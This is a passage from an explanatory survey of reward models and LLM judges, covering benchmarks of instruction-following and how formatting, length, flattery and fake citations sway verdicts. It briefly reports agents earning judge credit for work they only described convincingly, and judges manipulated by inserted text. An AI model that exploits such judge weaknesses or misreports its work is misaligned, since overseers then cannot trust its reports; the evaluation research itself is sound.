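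A formatting mistake can remove much of this sensitivity. Leaving out the marker that ends a response shrank the drop in score with a random prompt by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four models and by 0.57 in Tulu-3. A reward model calculates its score from the last position in the text, so a change there can affect how it uses everything before it.

Scores can also respond to parts of an instruction that should make no difference. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B gave identical responses systematically higher scores when the prompt specified a white or male person, even though the prompts differed only in that demographic attribute. A uniform shift would cancel out between responses to the same prompt. But the reward model also scored responses higher when they were paired with the version of the prompt they were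 written for, and this effect doesn't cancel out. Reinforcement learning with these scores would therefore encourage a chatbot to tailor its answers to the demographic attribute.

### Making each response right for one instruction

Random prompts are an easy test because the mismatch is so large. In *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) made a harder test, called Contrast Instructions, from pairs of similar instructions that need different responses. For example, one instruction asks for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow), and the other asks for those in additive models (red, green and blue). The researchers used software to select the pairs from existing datasets for question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrasing.

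The benchmark has two measures. *Response consistency* is how often a reward model, given one instruction, scores that instruction's response above the other response. *Instruction consistency* is how often a response gets a higher score with its own instruction than with the other instruction. The team's LLaMA-7B reward models averaged 53.6% on the first measure and 49.4% on the second, where guessing would give 50%. On ordinary preference pairs from the same datasets, they scored 75.6%. Three of the researchers judged 100 examples, and their majority verdicts were right 82.8% of the time on the first measure and 81.7% on the second. Some pairs are evidently unclear even to people, but the models still scored about 30 points lower than the researchers.

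The second measure is the weaker evidence because it compares scores across instructions, while the Bradley-Terry loss compares only responses to the same instruction. A model could do badly on this measure and still rank the responses to each instruction perfectly.

An evaluator can score near 50% on response consistency even when the instruction affects its scores. In the boiler example, both invented evaluators give the letter a lead of 1.5 points for polish. The first takes away 2.0 points when the landlord wants a plain sentence. Suppose it adds 2.0 when the landlord wants a gracious letter. The letter's lead is then −0.5 for the first request and 3.5 for the second, so the evaluator is right both times. The second evaluator has learned only a tenth of the fit term, so the letter leads by 1.3 and 1.7 points. Its scores change with the request, but it chooses the letter both times and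 is right once. A strong preference for polish pushes accuracy towards zero on LLMBar, where the polished response is always wrong, but towards 50% on response consistency, where each response is right for one of the instructions.

Ordinary tests can miss this problem almost entirely. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on pairs built the same way as the benchmark, which raised response consistency to 64.2% and instruction consistency to 62.9%, but accuracy on ordinary preference pairs rose by only one point, to 76.6%. They also trained two chatbots on StackExchange questions, one with a standard reward model and one with a fine-tuned reward model. Human raters scored the second chatbot's answers higher for usefulness (57.8% against 50.9%) but found them no more relevant (92.2% against 92.4%). The standard reward model already kept answers on topic but was worse at encouraging direct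 answers.

### RMGAP

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, extended the idea to four responses and tested newer evaluators. They built each of the 1,097 items in four steps:

1. They took a request from an existing dataset, such as one to define armed robbery.
2. Language models wrote four responses in clearly different styles, varying in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure.
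3. Another model read all four and wrote a new request for each, describing a situation in which that response would be the best choice. A terse, formal definition of armed robbery was matched with a request from somebody preparing legal documents, and a long, casual one with a request for an explanation to teenagers at a safety workshop.
4. A model reworded each request twice, giving twelve requests per item.

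Two language models reviewed the items, a third settled disagreements, and the researchers checked a random 20% by hand. For maths and coding problems, software also verified that the answers were correct, so that a response couldn't win by being the only right one.

An evaluator that ignored the request would rank the four responses in the same order every time. It would be right in exactly half of the pairs and would pick the best of four 25% of the time, however well or badly the responses were written. The table shows results for some of the 24 evaluators. The generative judge in the second row ranked all four responses at once. The last two rows are chat models trained with DPO, a method that learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. They score a response by how much more likely the model is to produce it after DPO than before.

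| Evaluator | Correct in pairs | Best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, generative judge | 69.8% | 49.3% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 45.3% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Zephyr-7B-Beta (DPO) | 54.5% | 29.9% |

The 70% figure should be compared with 50%, which an evaluator would get by ignoring the request. Any two responses appear together under both of their requests, so always preferring the same one is right half the time. If Skywork's model never switched its preference in the wrong direction, 70% accuracy means that it switched correctly for 40% of these pairs and preferred the same response under both requests for the other 60%. In the random-prompt test, the same model gave 99% of responses their highest score with the right prompt.

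Some of the 30% may not be real mistakes. Zhou and Li don't report how well people do on the full test, and all four responses answer the basic question. A teenager could learn what armed robbery is from the legal definition, so choosing it is a lesser failure than choosing the wrong response in LLMBar's cube example. Several generative judges scored below 50%, but they rated each response from 1 to 10 in whole numbers and a tie counted as wrong, so their low scores aren't evidence that they preferred the wrong response.

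The reworded requests test whether an evaluator ranks the responses in the same order when the user asks for the same thing in different words. Skywork's model ranked all four responses in the same order under all three wordings 58.0% of the time. Even swapping the two worst responses counts as a change. An evaluator that ignored the request would score 100%, so consistency is good only if the evaluator is also accurate. The two DPO models kept the same order 56% and 59% of the time, but their accuracy on pairs was only about five points above chance. Their rankings were fairly stable mainly because the request had little influence on which response they preferred.

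Qwen3-235B almost matched Skywork's model in accuracy but ranked the responses in the same order only 16.3% of the time. Zhou and Li attribute this to the difficulty of ranking four responses at once, which allows 24 possible orders. They also shuffled the responses before showing them to the judge, so some of the changes may come from the order of presentation instead of the new wording.

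## How often do current evaluators miss a broken instruction?

Current evaluators often miss a broken requirement, even when the response that breaks it is no better written than the alternatives. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, March 2026) tested 22 evaluators. The best, Google's Gemini-3-Pro, missed roughly two in five broken requirements, as estimated from its published scores. People missed about a third, and the small open model Qwen-2.5-7B missed nearly nine in ten. In a June 2026 test with more clear-cut requirements, the best evaluators did about as well as people.

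### How IF-RewardBench works

Most of LLMBar's wrong responses answer a different request, but chatbots often fail in smaller ways. An instruction may contain several *constraints*, such as a word limit, a format and a fact to include, and a response may keep four of them and break the fifth. Wen and colleagues built their benchmark around such failures:

1. They gathered instructions from 14 existing benchmarks and from real use of chatbots, and had a language model write more complex ones. After filtering, 842 remained, with an average of 5.4 constraints each.
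2. For each instruction, one of 16 language models wrote eight responses.
3. Two people independently judged whether each response kept each constraint, and a third resolved their disagreements. Where an existing benchmark supplied software to check the constraints, the researchers used that instead.
4. The researchers recorded a preference between two responses only if one did at least as well as the other on every constraint and better on at least one.
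5. Two reviewers checked each preference. The researchers kept it only if both found it correct and unambiguous, which left about 71%.

The finished benchmark has 6,011 responses and 9,145 preferences.

Suppose the landlord asks for one sentence that gives the day of the visit and mentions the boiler. Four responses might do as follows:

| Response | One sentence | Gives the day | Mentions the boiler |
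|---|---|---|---|
| A. "A plumber will come on Thursday to repair the boiler." | kept | kept | kept |
| B. "A plumber will come on Thursday." | kept | kept | broken |
| C. "A plumber will come soon." | kept | broken | broken |
| D. "Your boiler needs work. A plumber will come soon." | broken | broken | kept |

A is better than B, C and D, and B is better than C. B keeps more constraints than D, but the rule gives no preference between them because D mentions the boiler and B doesn't. It also gives no preference between C and D, which leaves four pairs with a preference.

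Wen and colleagues use *Kendall's tau* to measure how well a judge's ranking matches such preferences. In its simplest form, tau is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total. A judge that ranks the responses A, C, B, D gets three preferences right and one wrong, so its tau is (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one scores −1, and random rankings average 0. Wen and colleagues use a variant that also adjusts for ties.

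### Finding broken constraints on a checklist

In the easier of the benchmark's two tasks, the judge receives a checklist of the constraints and marks each one as kept or broken. The researchers score these marks with F1, which combines two quantities. For broken constraints, *precision* is the share of the judge's "broken" marks that are right, and *recall* is the share of broken constraints that the judge finds. Then

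F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 for kept constraints is calculated the same way. Suppose a response keeps eight constraints and breaks two, and the judge catches one broken constraint, misses the other, and wrongly marks a kept one as broken. On broken constraints, precision and recall are both 1/2, so F1 is 0.5. On kept constraints, both are 7/8, so F1 is 0.875. The same two mistakes lower F1 much more for broken constraints because there are fewer of them.

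The responses in IF-RewardBench keep 74.6% of their constraints, and this imbalance alone lowers the F1 on broken constraints. A judge that classified 90% of each kind correctly would have an F1 of about 0.93 on kept constraints and 0.82 on broken ones. The best comparison for a judge's score on broken constraints is therefore the human score, which comes from a separate group of people who did the same task. The last column of the table covers the harder task, in which the judge gets no checklist. A dash means the researchers reported no score.

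| Evaluator (March 2026) | F1, kept | F1, broken | Tau with checklist | Tau without checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 | – |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.897 | 0.628 | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 | – |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
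| Qwen-3-32B | 0.853 | 0.336 | 0.285 | 0.129 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.845 | 0.335 | 0.238 | 0.054 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.801 | 0.151 | 0.094 | 0.041 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | – | – | – | 0.133 |

The scores on kept constraints are a poor measure of a judge's ability, because a judge that marked every constraint as kept would score about 0.85. The scores on broken constraints vary far more.

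Together, the two F1 scores give a rough estimate of how many violations each judge missed. If responses keep 746 of 1,000 constraints and break 254, Gemini-3-Pro's scores correspond to about 103 missed violations and 39 false alarms, where it flags a kept constraint as broken. The human scores correspond to about 82 misses and 36 false alarms, and Qwen-2.5-7B's to about 225 misses and 97 false alarms. These counts are approximate because Wen and colleagues average F1 over instructions instead of pooling all the constraints. They suggest that Gemini-3-Pro raises about as many false alarms as people do and does worse mainly because it misses more violations.

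People themselves scored 0.744, which shows that some constraints are hard to judge. The models did comparatively well on constraints about numbers and formats, and trailed people most on constraints about style and situation, such as writing as a particular character. They also did worse when an instruction contained more constraints or when a stronger model had written the responses.

### Ranking without a checklist

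Without a checklist, the judge must identify the constraints itself. The generative judges compared responses two at a time, using a prompt with clearer directions than LLMBar's default: prioritise instruction-following and don't let length influence the judgment. Most still did worse than with a checklist. If a judge gives no ties, a tau of 0.513 means it orders about 76% of the pairs correctly, and the best reward model's 0.133 means about 57%. Judges fine-tuned to write out verdicts did no better, with RRM-32B scoring 0.072 and M-Prometheus-14B 0.020.

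*Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) offers a possible reason why precise instructions are difficult for reward models. The paper examines how well reward models' confidence matches their accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2. Models with well-matched confidence also tended to do well on the benchmark's safety questions, but the link was much weaker for mathematics and precise instructions. The paper suggests that this is because a small error in these tasks can mean complete failure. For example, a 51-word answer fails a 50-word limit even if it is almost identical to an answer that passes.

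### Why these scores don't measure the pull of polish

IF-RewardBench excludes pairs like the polished letter and the plain sentence in the boiler example. All the responses to an instruction come from the same model, so they tend to share its style. Reviewers also discarded pairs that differed greatly in style, format or writing quality, and pairs in which the response that broke more constraints was better written. The better response was the longer one in 49% of pairs, so length doesn't help a judge choose. A judge that gets a pair wrong has therefore usually missed a violation or given it too little weight, which Zhou and colleagues call a judgment error.

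Two of the same evaluators can usually reject a polished answer to the wrong question on LLMBar, but on IF-RewardBench they can barely tell which of two similar answers breaks a constraint. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly in 88.1% of LLMBar's adversarial pairs, close to Gemini-3-Flash's 88.7%, but its tau on IF-RewardBench was only 0.133, against Gemini-3-Flash's 0.513. Llama-3.3-70B scored 83.1% on LLMBar and 0.054 on IF-RewardBench.

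Even so, an evaluator that scores low on IF-RewardBench may still give weight to polish. The reviewers removed large differences in writing quality, but the small ones that remain can outweigh a broken constraint. If the better response is the more polished one about half the time, an evaluator swayed by polish will seem to be guessing. The same could happen on Shen and colleagues' Contrast Instructions.

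In one part of IF-RewardBench, most judges fell far below chance. Some instructions include a *system prompt*, the standing directions a developer gives a chatbot before the conversation starts. In 50 of these, taken from an earlier benchmark, the system prompt often conflicts with the user's message, and the correct response follows the system prompt. For example, one system prompt requires exactly one sentence in double quotation marks, but the user asks why Algiers is a good place for a holiday and wants at least two sentences in single quotation marks.

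Of the 16 evaluators tested on these instructions, only GPT-5-mini (0.211) and Gemini-3-Flash (0.161) scored above zero. GLM-4.6 scored −0.568, which means it got only about 22% of the pairs right. The written verdicts suggest that the judges detected the conflict but prioritized the user's latest request. In the Algiers case, GPT-5-mini also credited the wrong response with more substantive reasons, so the content may have contributed. These conflicts lower the averages but don't explain the reward models' weak results, since the Skywork model scored only 0.153 on single requests without a system prompt.

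### Reasoning, repeated votes and best-of-8

Wen and colleagues switched off reasoning before the verdict in two of the judge models, and both did worse. With a checklist, GLM-4.6's tau fell from 0.422 to 0.284, and Qwen-3-32B's from 0.285 to 0.253. They also asked each judge the same question several times and took the majority verdict. Five votes raised GLM-4.6 to 0.484 but Qwen-3-32B only to 0.296, and further votes added nothing. Voting can correct only mistakes that vary from run to run, not violations that a judge misses every time.

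To test how such differences matter in practice, the researchers ran a best-of-8 experiment on 300 new requests from a chat service. One model wrote eight responses to each request, and people checked each response against every constraint. Fifteen evaluators then each picked the response they rated highest. When the generative judges compared responses without a checklist, GPT-5-mini's picks met 85.7% of their constraints and Gemini-3-Flash's met 85.4%. The Skywork reward model's picks met 81.7%. Picks by Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked responses no better than chance on IF-RewardBench, met 79.6%.

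The best judge was therefore only about six points ahead of one that chose more or less at random. Eight responses from one model often keep and break much the same constraints, which limits what any judge can gain by choosing among them. Using a checklist made the strongest judges slightly worse, and GPT-5-mini's picks then kept 83.8% of the constraints. This is probably because several responses often received the same checklist score, and the researchers averaged over these ties. Comparing the responses directly could still separate them.

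### Partly kept constraints

A response can also satisfy a constraint only partly, so *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, May 2026) uses three labels: yes, partial and no. It contains 141 instructions, each with one response from a small Qwen model, and 653 human-labelled constraints. One instruction asks for two sentences without the letter "e". The response is "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." It gets a yes for both sentence count and grammar, but a no for avoiding the letter.

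The judging prompt explicitly told judges not to reward fluency, style or overall quality when a constraint was broken. Lee and colleagues report accuracy and *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. They also tested whether verdicts stayed the same in three situations:

- **Same input again.** The judge saw exactly the same text five times, with random sampling switched on.
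- **New layout.** The researchers reordered or reformatted the constraints, or moved sections of the judging prompt.
- **Reworded response.** A language model paraphrased or rearranged the response, and people checked that every label still applied. They accepted 201 of 282 rewrites.

The last three columns of the table give the percentage of verdicts that changed. For the repeated runs, this is the average over all pairs of runs. The judges reasoned before giving a verdict, except for the two small open models at the bottom.

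| Judge (May 2026) | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Same input again | New layout | Reworded response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 0.598 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.8% | 0.637 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.9% | 0.616 | 7.4 | 8.6 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 85.3% | 0.529 | 12.8 | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.0% | 0.441 | 18.1 | 10.5 | 4.5 |

Accuracy is almost useless for comparing these judges. Of the 653 labels, 555 are "yes", so a judge that always answered "yes" would be right 85.0% of the time, ahead of every model in the table except Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-4B. Its macro-F1 would be only 0.306. All five models score higher than that, so they detect some violations. They are weakest on partly kept constraints, which most judges mark as "yes" more often than as "partial". The benchmark has only 33 "partial" and 65 "no" labels, so small differences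 in macro-F1 mean little.

Rewording a response changed few verdicts, and the changes didn't consistently make the judges less accurate. When rewording changed whether a verdict was correct, it fixed a mistake in 48% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 69% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and introduced one in the rest. The judges are therefore fairly stable, but these results don't show whether more polished writing would sway them, because the rewrites weren't meant to be better written than the originals.

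### One requirement at a time

IF-RewardBench and MCJudgeBench both gave judges the whole list of constraints at once, which may have lowered the scores. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with checking each requirement separately. When GPT-4.1 explained its reasoning, its balanced accuracy across kept and broken requirements was 70.4% with the whole list and 82.2% with one requirement at a time. Without an explanation, the figures were 63.4% and 75.5%. Wen and colleagues chose the whole-list method because it was cheaper and because earlier work had found that it suited reasoning models, so it may lower the newest judges' scores less than it lowered GPT-4.1's.

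Judges also vary greatly in leniency. Pan and colleagues had three judges assess the same set of responses from a small Qwen model. When the judges checked the whole list of requirements at once and gave no explanation, GPT-5.1 marked 55% of the requirements as met and GPT-4o marked 80%. When they checked each requirement separately and explained each verdict, the range across the three judges narrowed to 62% to 74%.

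The hard part of *RubricEval*, which appeared in March 2026, contains 1,452 requirements on which four models had repeatedly disagreed. Gemini-3-Pro reached a balanced accuracy of 83.0% on them, GPT-5.1 72.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 55.7%, where guessing would give 50%. As with LLMBar, the way the requirements were selected makes these scores a poor guide to error rates in ordinary use. The labels are also imperfect. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, labeled the hard part, and people agreed with 85% of a sample of labels from the whole benchmark.

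### Judges tested since June 2026

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, June 2026) found that some LLM judges were about as accurate as people. Its benchmark has 2,458 human-labeled requirements, each applied to a long research report or to the record of a coding agent's work. On the reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, compared with 94.5% for people. On the coding records, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% and people 90.5%.

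Rough counts from IF-RewardBench give a balanced accuracy of about 77% for Gemini-3-Pro and about 81% for people. People also scored much higher on the June benchmark, so better models can't fully explain the higher scores there. Peng and colleagues removed subjective or ambiguous requirements and had judges check the rest one at a time. When they put four or five requirements about a coding record into one call, every model they tested did worse, often by more than ten points.

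In most of the remaining mistakes, judges either treated partial evidence as full compliance or demanded something the requirement didn't mention. In a simplified example based on a real case, a coding assistant has a hidden rule never to reveal secret keys and never to mention the rule itself. A user asks for a key, and the assistant refuses, citing the rule. The requirement being judged is that the assistant must not disclose its hidden instructions, but the judge passes the response because it kept the key secret, which is a different requirement.

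Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 mostly made different mistakes, which overlapped by an average of 16% on the reports and 21% on the coding records. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found much more overlap among cheaper judges. In September 2026, they tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on requirements for chemistry answers and health advice, and the judges were right 70 to 80% of the time. These results are only indirect evidence about broken instructions, because the requirements describe what a good answer should contain, not what a user asked for.

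Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no explanation. When Jev was confidently wrong, the three language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time. Independent errors would have given about 50%. Some of these shared errors may be faults in the human labels, since much of the data consists of quality ratings on which people often disagree. Where the errors are real, another judge of the same sort would catch few of them.

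Judges of AI agents can also give an agent credit for work that it only describes convincingly. *OmniStepBench* (September 2026), a test of agents, used a second model to audit favourable verdicts that met certain warning signs. The audit found 143 that the record of the agent's actions didn't support. In many of them, the judge had accepted plausible reasoning as proof that the agent had completed the task. The audit covered only suspicious verdicts, so it gives no overall error rate. It also doesn't show whether clumsier accounts would have convinced the judges less easily.

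## Which surface features sway evaluators, and do classifiers and generative judges differ?

Attractive formatting and extra length sway most evaluators more than fake citations or confident wording do. The best classifiers (reward models) and the best generative judges are about equally hard to sway, but small classifiers are harder to sway than small generative judges. The main evidence comes from JudgeBiasBench, for which Zhou and colleagues took pairs of responses that people had already compared, made the worse one look more attractive, and counted how often judges switched to it.

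### How JudgeBiasBench works

The researchers tested seven surface features: length, formatting (which they call "beauty"), assertiveness, concreteness, authority, flattery and emotional tone. Concreteness means specific figures and technical terms, and authority means citations, real or invented. They built the test for each feature in three steps:

1. They sampled 500 pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference, a large collection of human-labelled preference pairs. Except in the length test, they left out pairs whose worse response was more than twice as long as the better one.
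2. Gemini-2.0-Flash rewrote both responses. It added the feature to the worse response and weakened or removed it in the better one, while changing as little else as possible.
3. A stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, compared the rewritten responses. The researchers kept the pair only if its verdict matched the original human preference.

The last step removed rewrites that changed more than the surface. In one case, the user wrote "I want to argue with you", and the rewrite turned the worse response into a well-organised guide to debating, which was more useful than the originally better response. This left 2,380 of the 3,500 pairs. Two PhD students checked a sample of 100 and found that the feature was present in 95 and the original ranking still held in 97.

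Zhou and colleagues measure a judge's susceptibility with the *Bias Sensitivity Rate*, the share of its originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the rewriting:

rate = (pairs right before and wrong after) / (pairs right before).

Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 original pairs right, and 16 of those 80 verdicts flip after the feature is added. Its rate is 16/80, or 20%. The rate excludes the 20 pairs the judge originally got wrong, to keep out most plain judgment errors.

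### Which features flip the most verdicts

The table gives the rate, in percent, for five of the features.

| Evaluator | Length | Formatting | Assertiveness | Concreteness | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Generative judges** | | | | | |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 5.9 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 9.0 | 1.4 | 5.8 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 22.4 | 17.7 | 12.5 | 12.9 |
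| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.0 | 41.1 | 35.3 | 45.5 | 28.2 |
| Prometheus-7B | 51.2 | 53.2 | 68.4 | 68.6 | 62.5 |
| **Reward models** | | | | | |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 15.5 | 20.4 | 6.3 | 7.9 | 3.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM | 38.2 | 35.2 | 20.7 | 18.9 | 6.3 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 21.4 | 50.2 | 28.1 | 26.8 | 12.4 |

Formatting is the most consistent weakness of the reward models. For each of the seven that Zhou and colleagues tested, it flipped at least a fifth of the correct verdicts, whereas citations never flipped more than an eighth. The generative judges vary more. Length flipped 30.5% of the correct verdicts of OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, but citations flipped only 5.6%. Claude-3.7-Sonnet was twice as sensitive to formatting as to length.

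Prometheus-7B, a generative judge fine-tuned for evaluation, did worst on most features. It flipped 62 to 69% of its correct verdicts for assertiveness, concreteness and citations. Random guessing would flip about half, so these features made it favour the worse response. Most entries in the table come from 200 to 300 originally correct verdicts, which gives a rate of 20% a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so small differences between judges mean little.

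### Comparing the two kinds of judge

The published overall rates are 10.2% for Claude-3.7-Sonnet, 11.4% for both Skywork-Reward-V2 models, 35.2% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 42.4% for Prometheus-7B. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the generative judges were given twelve tests and the reward models only nine. The three extra tests changed the order of the responses, told the judge that most people preferred the worse one, or inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two. These changes can't affect a reward model, because it reads one response at a time.

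Two of the nine shared tests don't concern surface quality either. They test for gender and race bias by adding a statement such as "I am a woman" to the start of the better response. The next table gives recalculated rates for all nine shared tests and for the seven surface features alone, with each test weighted by its number of pairs, following Zhou and colleagues.

| Evaluator | All tests taken | Nine shared tests | Seven surface features |
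|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 12.4 | 9.1 | 7.6 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 10.2 | 8.5 | 7.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 11.4 | 11.4 | 9.7 |
| o4-mini | 12.3 | 14.1 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.2 | 20.8 | 19.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM | 23.3 | 23.3 | 20.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 35.2 | 34.5 | 38.6 |
| Prometheus-7B | 42.4 | 51.8 | 57.8 |

Kimi-K2 looks slightly worse than the Skywork model on the published figures but slightly better on the tests they share. Prometheus-7B looks better than it should because it was fairly resistant to the three extra manipulations.

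Zhou and colleagues conclude that general-purpose generative judges are more robust than specialised ones. That is true of the largest models, but Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-R1 are many times larger than the seven reward models, which all have about 8 billion parameters. On the surface features, the reward models' rates range from 9.5% to 23.4%, while those of the five generative judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters range from 19.6% to 57.8%. Among these five, the three that developers had fine-tuned for judging did worse than the two ordinary chat models. A developer who can only run a small judge would therefore do better with a good reward model, at least on these tests.

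Reward models with the same ordinary accuracy can differ in robustness. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B both judged 83% of the original pairs correctly, but their rates on the nine tests were 23.3% and 11.4%, respectively. Rewriting reduced the better response's average score lead by 36% in the first model and by 7% in the second. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to Skywork's larger and more carefully filtered training data.

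Other reward models fit that explanation. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on JudgeBiasBench's rewritten pairs, and they chose correctly 58 to 74% of the time. The smallest, a Skywork-Reward-V2 model with 1.7 billion parameters, scored highest. The same five averaged only 33% on a set of human votes from Chatbot Arena in which style conflicts with the preferred response. As on LLMBar, a score this low points to a systematic bias rather than ordinary error.

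### What a flipped verdict means

Whether a verdict flips depends on how far ahead the better response was, as well as on how much weight the judge gives to polish. Suppose a reward model scores the plain sentence about the boiler 0.5 points above the letter. If an invented citation to a landlords' handbook adds 0.6 points to the letter, the verdict flips. In a model that scores the sentence 2 points above the letter, the same 0.6 points would not change the verdict. A judge can therefore have a high flip rate because it overvalues polish or because its scores barely reflect what makes the better response better.

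Some flips have nothing to do with the added feature. Across the nine tests, rewriting turned 288 of the Skywork Llama model's correct verdicts into wrong ones and 243 of its wrong verdicts into correct ones. Making the worse response more attractive can't explain those corrections. The rewrites must have changed something else, and the filter favoured pairs in which the better response was clearly better afterwards. The difference between 288 and 243 is small enough to be chance. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM, the counts were 588 and 161, so the rewrites clearly pulled its verdicts toward the worse response. The low rates of the best judges may therefore overstate how much polish sways them.

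The filter may also make the test too easy. It removed every pair in which the added feature misled Gemini-2.5-Pro, along with the pairs in which the rewrite really changed the ranking. LLMBar's filter, by contrast, kept the pairs that a judge got wrong.

JudgeBiasBench tests how much polish sways a judge, but it does not isolate whether the judge ignores instructions. The human labels record which response was better overall, and the other may be worse only because it contains a false statement, so a judge that ignored instructions could still get a low rate. A judge that reads instructions carefully could also get a high rate if it gives polish too much weight.

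*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier catalogue of biases, shows why a test of this kind needs correct labels. It introduced CALM, which covers twelve biases, and applied it to six generative judges. For most biases, CALM mainly measures how often a verdict stays the same after a change to the responses or the judging prompt, whether or not the verdict was right. Claude-3.5 kept 86.5% of its verdicts when one response gained a fake citation, but even when it repeated an unchanged comparison, it kept only 91.5%. For GPT-4-Turbo the figures were 84.6% and 85.6%, so the citations had almost no measurable effect on its verdicts.

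Emotional wording changed many more verdicts, and the judges kept only 65 to 80% of their original ones. The judges mostly disfavored the emotional version. Their accuracy tended to fall when emotion was added to the better response and rise when it was added to the worse one. A count of changed verdicts would not distinguish this aversion from an attraction to emotional prose.

### Do people like the same features?

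People share some of these preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared evaluators with human votes on about 100 questions for each of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote each response to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Because both versions were rewrites, they should have differed mainly in that feature. Three people voted on each pair.

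The evaluators preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but so did most people. The four reward models disagreed with the majority vote on only about 15% of these pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. One jargon example replaced a plain remark that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure with a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

The two kinds of evaluator differed most on flattery. The generative judges (Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-4o and Claude-3.7-Sonnet) chose the flattering version roughly 75 to 85% of the time, while people and the reward models chose it about 50% of the time. All four reward models were trained on the same collection of preference data, so their result may reflect that collection more than reward models in general.

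These votes make the formatting results in JudgeBiasBench seem less concerning. It is reasonable to prefer the neater layout when two responses are otherwise equally good, unless the instruction rules out that layout.

### Are side-by-side comparisons easier to sway than separate scores?

How a generative judge gives its verdict may matter as much as which model it is. In *absolute scoring*, the judge rates each response separately, while in a *pairwise comparison* it sees two responses and chooses one. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on four open models.

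Their first experiment used 400 requests, each with a question and three formatting rules that software could check. GPT-4 wrote a response that obeyed all three rules, then rewrote it to be more assertive, long-winded or flattering without breaking any. The judging prompt asked only how well the responses followed the rules, so the right verdict was always a tie. When comparing responses side by side, the judges could declare a tie but almost never did.

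The second experiment used pairs from MT-Bench. The researchers recorded which response each judge preferred, had OpenAI's o3-mini add one of the three features to the other response, and asked the judge to choose again. The table gives the results in percent, with flips averaged over the three features.

| Judge | Ties, side by side | Ties, separate scores | Flips, side by side | Flips, separate scores |
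|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.4 | 84.6 | 32.8 | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.2 | 93.2 | 37.8 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6.5 | 86.5 | 38.0 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.3 | 88.0 | 32.3 | 8.9 |

Verdicts flipped about 35% of the time when judges compared responses and about 9% when they scored them separately, and the large judges were no steadier than the small ones. Part of the gap may come from the 1-to-7 scoring scale, because a small rise that would decide a comparison may not be enough to put the altered response ahead. MT-Bench also has no checkable right answers, so some flips may have corrected a poor first verdict.

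Another test with the checkable rules is closer to the boiler case. One response kept all the rules and the other broke one, two or three of them. Making the rule-breaking response more assertive sharply reduced the judges' accuracy in side-by-side comparisons, especially when it broke only one or two rules. Accuracy hardly changed when the judges scored each response separately.

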